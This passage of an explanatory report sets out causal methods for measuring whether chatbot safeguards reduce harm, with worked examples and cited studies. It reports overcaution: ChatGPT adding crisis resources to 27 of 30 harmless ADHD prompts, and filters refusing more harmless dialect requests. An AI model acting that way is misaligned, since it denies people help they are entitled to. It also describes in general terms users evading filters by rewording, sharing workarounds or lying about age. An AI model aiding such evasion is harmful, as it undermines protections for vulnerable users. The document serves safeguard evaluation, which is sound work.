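In a phased release, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but in random order. If engineers need eight weeks to extend it to all users anyway, randomising the order adds no delay. However, rare harms are hard to measure in such a short window. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a year, the trial needs about 31 million users per arm to detect a halving of that rate within eight weeks.

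### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Many filters give each request a risk score and block everything above a fixed value. Blocked and allowed requests therefore never have the same score, but those just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike apart from the blocking. An analyst can estimate the effect of blocking near the cut-off by comparing what the senders in these two groups do next.

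Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, and the company can find out which users later cause harm.

| Risk score of the user's first request | Blocked? | Users who cause harm, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76–0.78 | no | 30 |
| 0.78–0.80 | no | 34 |
| 0.80–0.82 | yes | 20 |
| 0.82–0.84 | yes | 24 |

Comparing the two middle rows gives a reduction of 14 per 10,000, but this is too small because risk rises with the score. Harm increases by 4 per band on each side of the cut-off, so lines through the midpoints of the bands reach 36 at the cut-off from below and 18 from above. The estimated effect is a reduction of 18 per 10,000, or half.

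This estimate applies only to requests that score near 0.80. People whose requests score 0.99 may be much more determined, and the filter may barely slow them down. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changes at 0.80. If the company sends blocked requests to a human reviewer, the estimate combines the effects of blocking and review.

The design fails if users reword their requests to stay under the cut-off. Suppose there are 10,000 users just below it and 10,000 just above, with 30 future cases of harm in each group, and the filter prevents none of them. If 2,000 determined users above the cut-off, who account for 18 of the cases, learn to soften their wording and move below it, there will be 48 cases among 12,000 users below and 12 among 8,000 above. The filter will then appear to reduce harm even though it has no effect.

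| | Just below the cut-off | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Cases of harm | 48 | 12 |
| Cases per 10,000 | 40 | 15 |

The filter now seems to prevent 25 cases per 10,000. The bunching of users below the cut-off is a warning sign that a company should look for before trusting the estimate. Using the score of each person's first request, as in the earlier example, helps unless people have already learned from others what gets through.

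Age limits create cut-offs too. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, and in August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts of users aged 13 to 17. Researchers could compare people a few months either side of 18, if they allowed for other changes at that age. But users can lie about their age. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects like middle-school homework. Even when the testers said they were 13, ChatGPT did not move the accounts to the teen version. A comparison by registered age would count real teenagers who registered this way as adults.

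### Phased release and difference-in-differences

When a company releases a safeguard region by region without randomising the order, the regions may differ from the start. Difference-in-differences compares how much each one changes. Suppose that reports of harm per 100,000 users fall from 8 to 5 where the safeguard arrives early, and from 7 to 6 over the same period where it arrives late. The estimated effect is

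(5 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −3 + 1 = −2.

The method uses the late region's fall of 1 to estimate how much reports in the early region would have fallen without the safeguard. The regions can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the safeguard they would have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends. If reports in the early region would have fallen by 2 anyway, the true effect is only −1. Analysts can check whether reports in the regions changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but this does not prove that they would have continued to.

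A company that releases a safeguard first where harm has just peaked will probably see harm fall there with or without the safeguard. One of the specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered phased releases an underused opportunity, because companies often release products gradually anyway. Phased releases are most useful when server capacity or some other practical constraint sets the order.

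*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in US states. If some become law at different times, researchers could make similar comparisons between states. But legislators may act because harm is rising in their state, and a company may follow the strictest law everywhere, which would leave no unprotected state to compare.

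### A phased release that changed the text but not the outcome

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org. The site fully launched the tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in October 2023, eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. The researchers compared changes in the four countries, using about 279,000 petitions from before the tool existed and from those eleven weeks.

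| Measure | Estimated effect of access (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Median length | +54 words (47 to 60), from 110 |
| Reading level | +1.5 school grades (1.1 to 1.8), from grade 8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063), from 0.240 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

Independent raters also judged petitions produced with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Before the release, petitions with those qualities tended to do better, so a team that judged the tool by the quality of its text would have predicted more successful petitions. After the release, quality became a weaker or even negative predictor of success. The tool had changed the relationship between the surrogate outcome (writing quality) and the real one (petition success), as Google's penalty for shortcuts did.

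The interval for comments rules out an improvement of more than 1.3 points but is compatible with no effect. Trends in Australia had matched those in the other three countries before the release. But because Australia was the only main control country, the estimate includes the effects of anything that happened only there, and Australians voted in a national referendum two weeks into the comparison. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India as controls and when they used only petitions on non-civic topics.

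Their evidence that the tool made petitions less successful is weaker. Among people who wrote one petition before the release and another after it, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. Among people who had no access either time, the odds fell by 18%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between these two declines could easily be due to chance, although Corpus and colleagues emphasise the first. The odds fell most, by 34%, among people who had access both times, so gaining access does not explain the pattern.

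Change.org probably has better evidence, because it tested the tool on some users and not others for 26 weeks before the full launch. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude this period because they could not tell who had access. Outside researchers who study a safeguard will often face the same problem, which a company could solve by recording and sharing which users got the safeguard.

### When trends are not parallel

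Parallel trends can fail because of an unmeasured factor. Suppose more users in the early region are students, whose distress rises before exams. The subtraction removes only fixed differences between the regions, so this seasonal difference would remain. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by requiring trends to match only among people who are alike in both their recorded characteristics and the unmeasured factor.

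Researchers cannot sort people by a hidden factor, so the method uses two proxies for it. The first reflects the factor but has no direct link to which group a person is in. For online experiments, Park and colleagues suggest using past use of unrelated features as this proxy. The second, such as the speed of a person's connection, helps to predict the person's group but does not directly affect the change in outcomes. Together, the proxies can correct for the hidden factor if they carry enough information about it.

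The method was designed for drug trials in which the control group eventually gets the drug, so researchers need outside data to estimate how that group would have fared without it. A phased release of a safeguard creates the same problem once the last region gets it. Park and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a partly simulated Alzheimer's trial. Its central assumption can't be confirmed, although data from several earlier periods can sometimes refute it. For a safeguard, finding two convincing proxies for a user's intent may be harder than randomising the release.

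### Harm that moves to another service

People blocked by a safeguard often have other ways to get what they want, so even a randomised trial can produce a wrong estimate of its effect. Marketers who withhold a coupon rarely have to worry about customers working around the decision.

Suppose 100 users in each arm would cause harm with a chatbot's help. In the treatment arm, the filter blocks 60 of them, but 45 of those get the same help from a model without safeguards. The number of harmful users falls by 60% in the company's logs, but the true reduction is 15%. Researchers can measure the true reduction if they follow people instead of accounts and count harm wherever people got help. That 15% is the effect of one company acting alone. If every service adopted the filter, the 45 would have fewer other sources of help, and the benefit could be much larger than the effect measured in any single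 company's trial.

In a phased release, displacement can count twice, because it lowers the figure in the early region and raises it in the late one. In the earlier example, reports fell from 8 to 5 in the early region and from 7 to 6 in the late one. Suppose the regions are the same size and some users in the early region disguise their location to reach the unprotected version. If this moves one report per 100,000 users to the late region, the later figures would have been 6 and 5 without the move. Reports would then have fallen by 2 in both regions, so the whole estimated effect of −2 is due to displacement.

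### Attackers who adapt

People also learn to get around a safeguard. If it prevents 60% of harm in its first month, 30% in the second and 15% in the third, a one-month trial will find 60%, while the average over three months is 35%. Continuing the trial would reveal the decline but would leave the control group unprotected for longer.

Sharing workarounds makes small trials especially misleading. Suppose each attacker who meets the filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a workaround and posting it online, after which the filter is useless. If the trial includes 100 attackers who meet the filter, there is a 90% chance that nobody posts a workaround and the filter seems to hold. After a full release to 10,000 attackers, someone will almost certainly post one. Randomisation cannot correct for this kind of interference. The company can pay skilled testers to attack the filter before release,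 then watch for workarounds once it is released.

Attackers can also bias the result in the other direction. If some of them, including some in the control group, leave the service because they heard about the filter, harm falls in both arms. The difference between the arms then understates how much the filter reduced harm on the service, although those attackers may have gone elsewhere.

### Harm that no log records

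Most harm begins after the conversation log ends, and the victim may not be a user. If someone turns another person's photograph into a sexual image, the person pictured may never find out, and so may never report it. A company that restricts its image tool can count the requests it blocks, but that count does not measure the number of victims.

If a company learns of half the cases in each arm, the measured difference will be half the true one, but the percentage reduction will be right. The problem is more serious when a safeguard changes how much harm people report. Suppose it reduces the true number of cases from 10 to 7 per 100,000 users, but also encourages people to seek help, so that the share of cases recorded rises from 40% to 60%. The recorded number then rises from 4 to 4.2 per 100,000, and a safeguard that prevented 30% of harm seems to have increased it slightly. Researchers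 should use a source that the safeguard does not affect, such as a survey of a random sample from each arm or, with permission, death records.

### What companies and outside testers have measured

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. The table compares this reduction with OpenAI's test results, converting the published pass rates from the automated tests into reductions in failures.

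| Type of conversation | Fall in real use | Fall on automated tests | Fall judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with the August 2025 version, but the clinicians compared it with an older model, so the last column is not a direct check on the others. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card includes further comparisons of the August and October versions, using language models as graders.

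The figures for real use come from before and after the update, with no group that kept the old model. Over the same period, OpenAI expanded access to crisis helplines and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, and the mix of users may have changed. Even so, such large falls both in real use and on tests are good evidence that the replies improved by OpenAI's standards, but they do not show how many people were better off. OpenAI could have started to find out by delaying the update for a small random group of users and surveying both groups.

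OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later safeguard, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes increased safe replies by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests about harm to others. Like the uplift ratio, these figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could raise safe replies from 20% to 30%, which cuts unsafe replies by an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters. The tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so neither figure measures the effect in ordinary use. OpenAI also compared everyday replies with and without the notes and found no meaningful user preference.

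The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT for Teens from outside. Before and after the launch, its testers sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
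| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Chance could explain the fall in the third row, since a rough 95% interval runs from an 11-point fall to a 5-point rise. The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after it for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

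The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but acknowledges that any change in the underlying model would be mixed up with the effect of the teen settings. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two effects. For example, if hotline referrals on adult accounts had fallen by 8 points, only 2 points of the 10-point fall on teen accounts would be due to the new settings, assuming the model change affected both types of account equally.

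The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that some had not been linked that long. It disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Even if all the accounts had been ready, seeing no alerts from a dozen of them would be consistent with a system that alerts parents in up to about a fifth of such cases. That rate would still be far from reliable, but the test cannot measure whether an alert makes a teenager safer.

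According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Counts of blocked requests or alerts would add little to the existing evidence, much less than a comparison of outcomes for similar users with and without a safeguard.

### Who gets refused and who gets protected

A safeguard can fail a group by refusing its members' harmless requests or by failing to prevent harm among them. The first failure is easier to audit because a reviewer can usually recognise harmless requests, unlike persuadables, by reading them. An auditor can therefore directly measure how often a filter refuses such requests.

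Suppose a filter performs as follows on 100,000 requests in standard English and 100,000 in a dialect, with 100 dangerous requests in each set.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% (about 2,000) | 5% (about 5,000) |
| Dangerous requests missed | 10% (10) | 30% (30) |

The filter refuses a larger share of dialect speakers' harmless requests and misses a larger share of their dangerous ones. Making it stricter for them would catch more dangerous requests but refuse even more harmless ones, and making it more lenient would do the reverse. The company needs to make the filter more accurate on the dialect by using better training data.

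An auditor can test whether a filter wrongly refuses more requests in a dialect by writing the same harmless requests in the dialect and in the standard language, then running both versions through the filter. With about 580 requests in each version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 2% and 5%. Fewer would be enough if the analysis pairs the two versions of each request. The same method works for different languages if translators preserve the meaning. This method isolates the effect of wording, but people who speak the dialect may also ask about different things. To measure how often they face wrongful refusals, the auditor needs a random sample of their own requests.

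Unnecessary warnings are a milder version of the same error. The Youth AI Safety Institute's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. Teenagers who often see such messages may stop reading them.

Differences in protection between groups are much harder to measure. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a trial would need 47 million users per arm to detect that a safeguard halved a 1-in-100,000 harm within that group, assuming the group has the same risk as everyone else. Detecting a difference between groups would take even more users. For most groups, auditors will have to compare replies or other surrogate outcomes instead.

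Some of the relevant groups, such as users who feel a strong bond with a chatbot, do not appear in discrimination law. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to vulnerable users and found that when bonded users asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave advice 19 percentage points less often than it did to other users and offered warmth 10 points more often. On Replika, bonded users got more advice when they described distress caused by something outside the conversation. These comparisons were exploratory, and on Replika and Character.AI the content of the conversation mattered more than who the user was. An auditor should therefore compare groups on similar conversations before attributing a difference to the group.

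Young children may get the least protection from safeguards that depend on age. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*. Those with their own accounts must have given a false age. After the teen launch, ChatGPT's replies to the institute's mental health prompts were shorter but harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one.

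An audit by registered age can miss this problem. Suppose a safeguard prevents 10 cases of harm per 10,000 teenagers who register truthfully, but a fifth of teenagers register as adults and get no protection. The benefit among all teenagers is then 8 per 10,000. If the teenagers who register as adults have twice the risk of the others, they account for a third of the harm that teenagers would suffer without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents none of that third.
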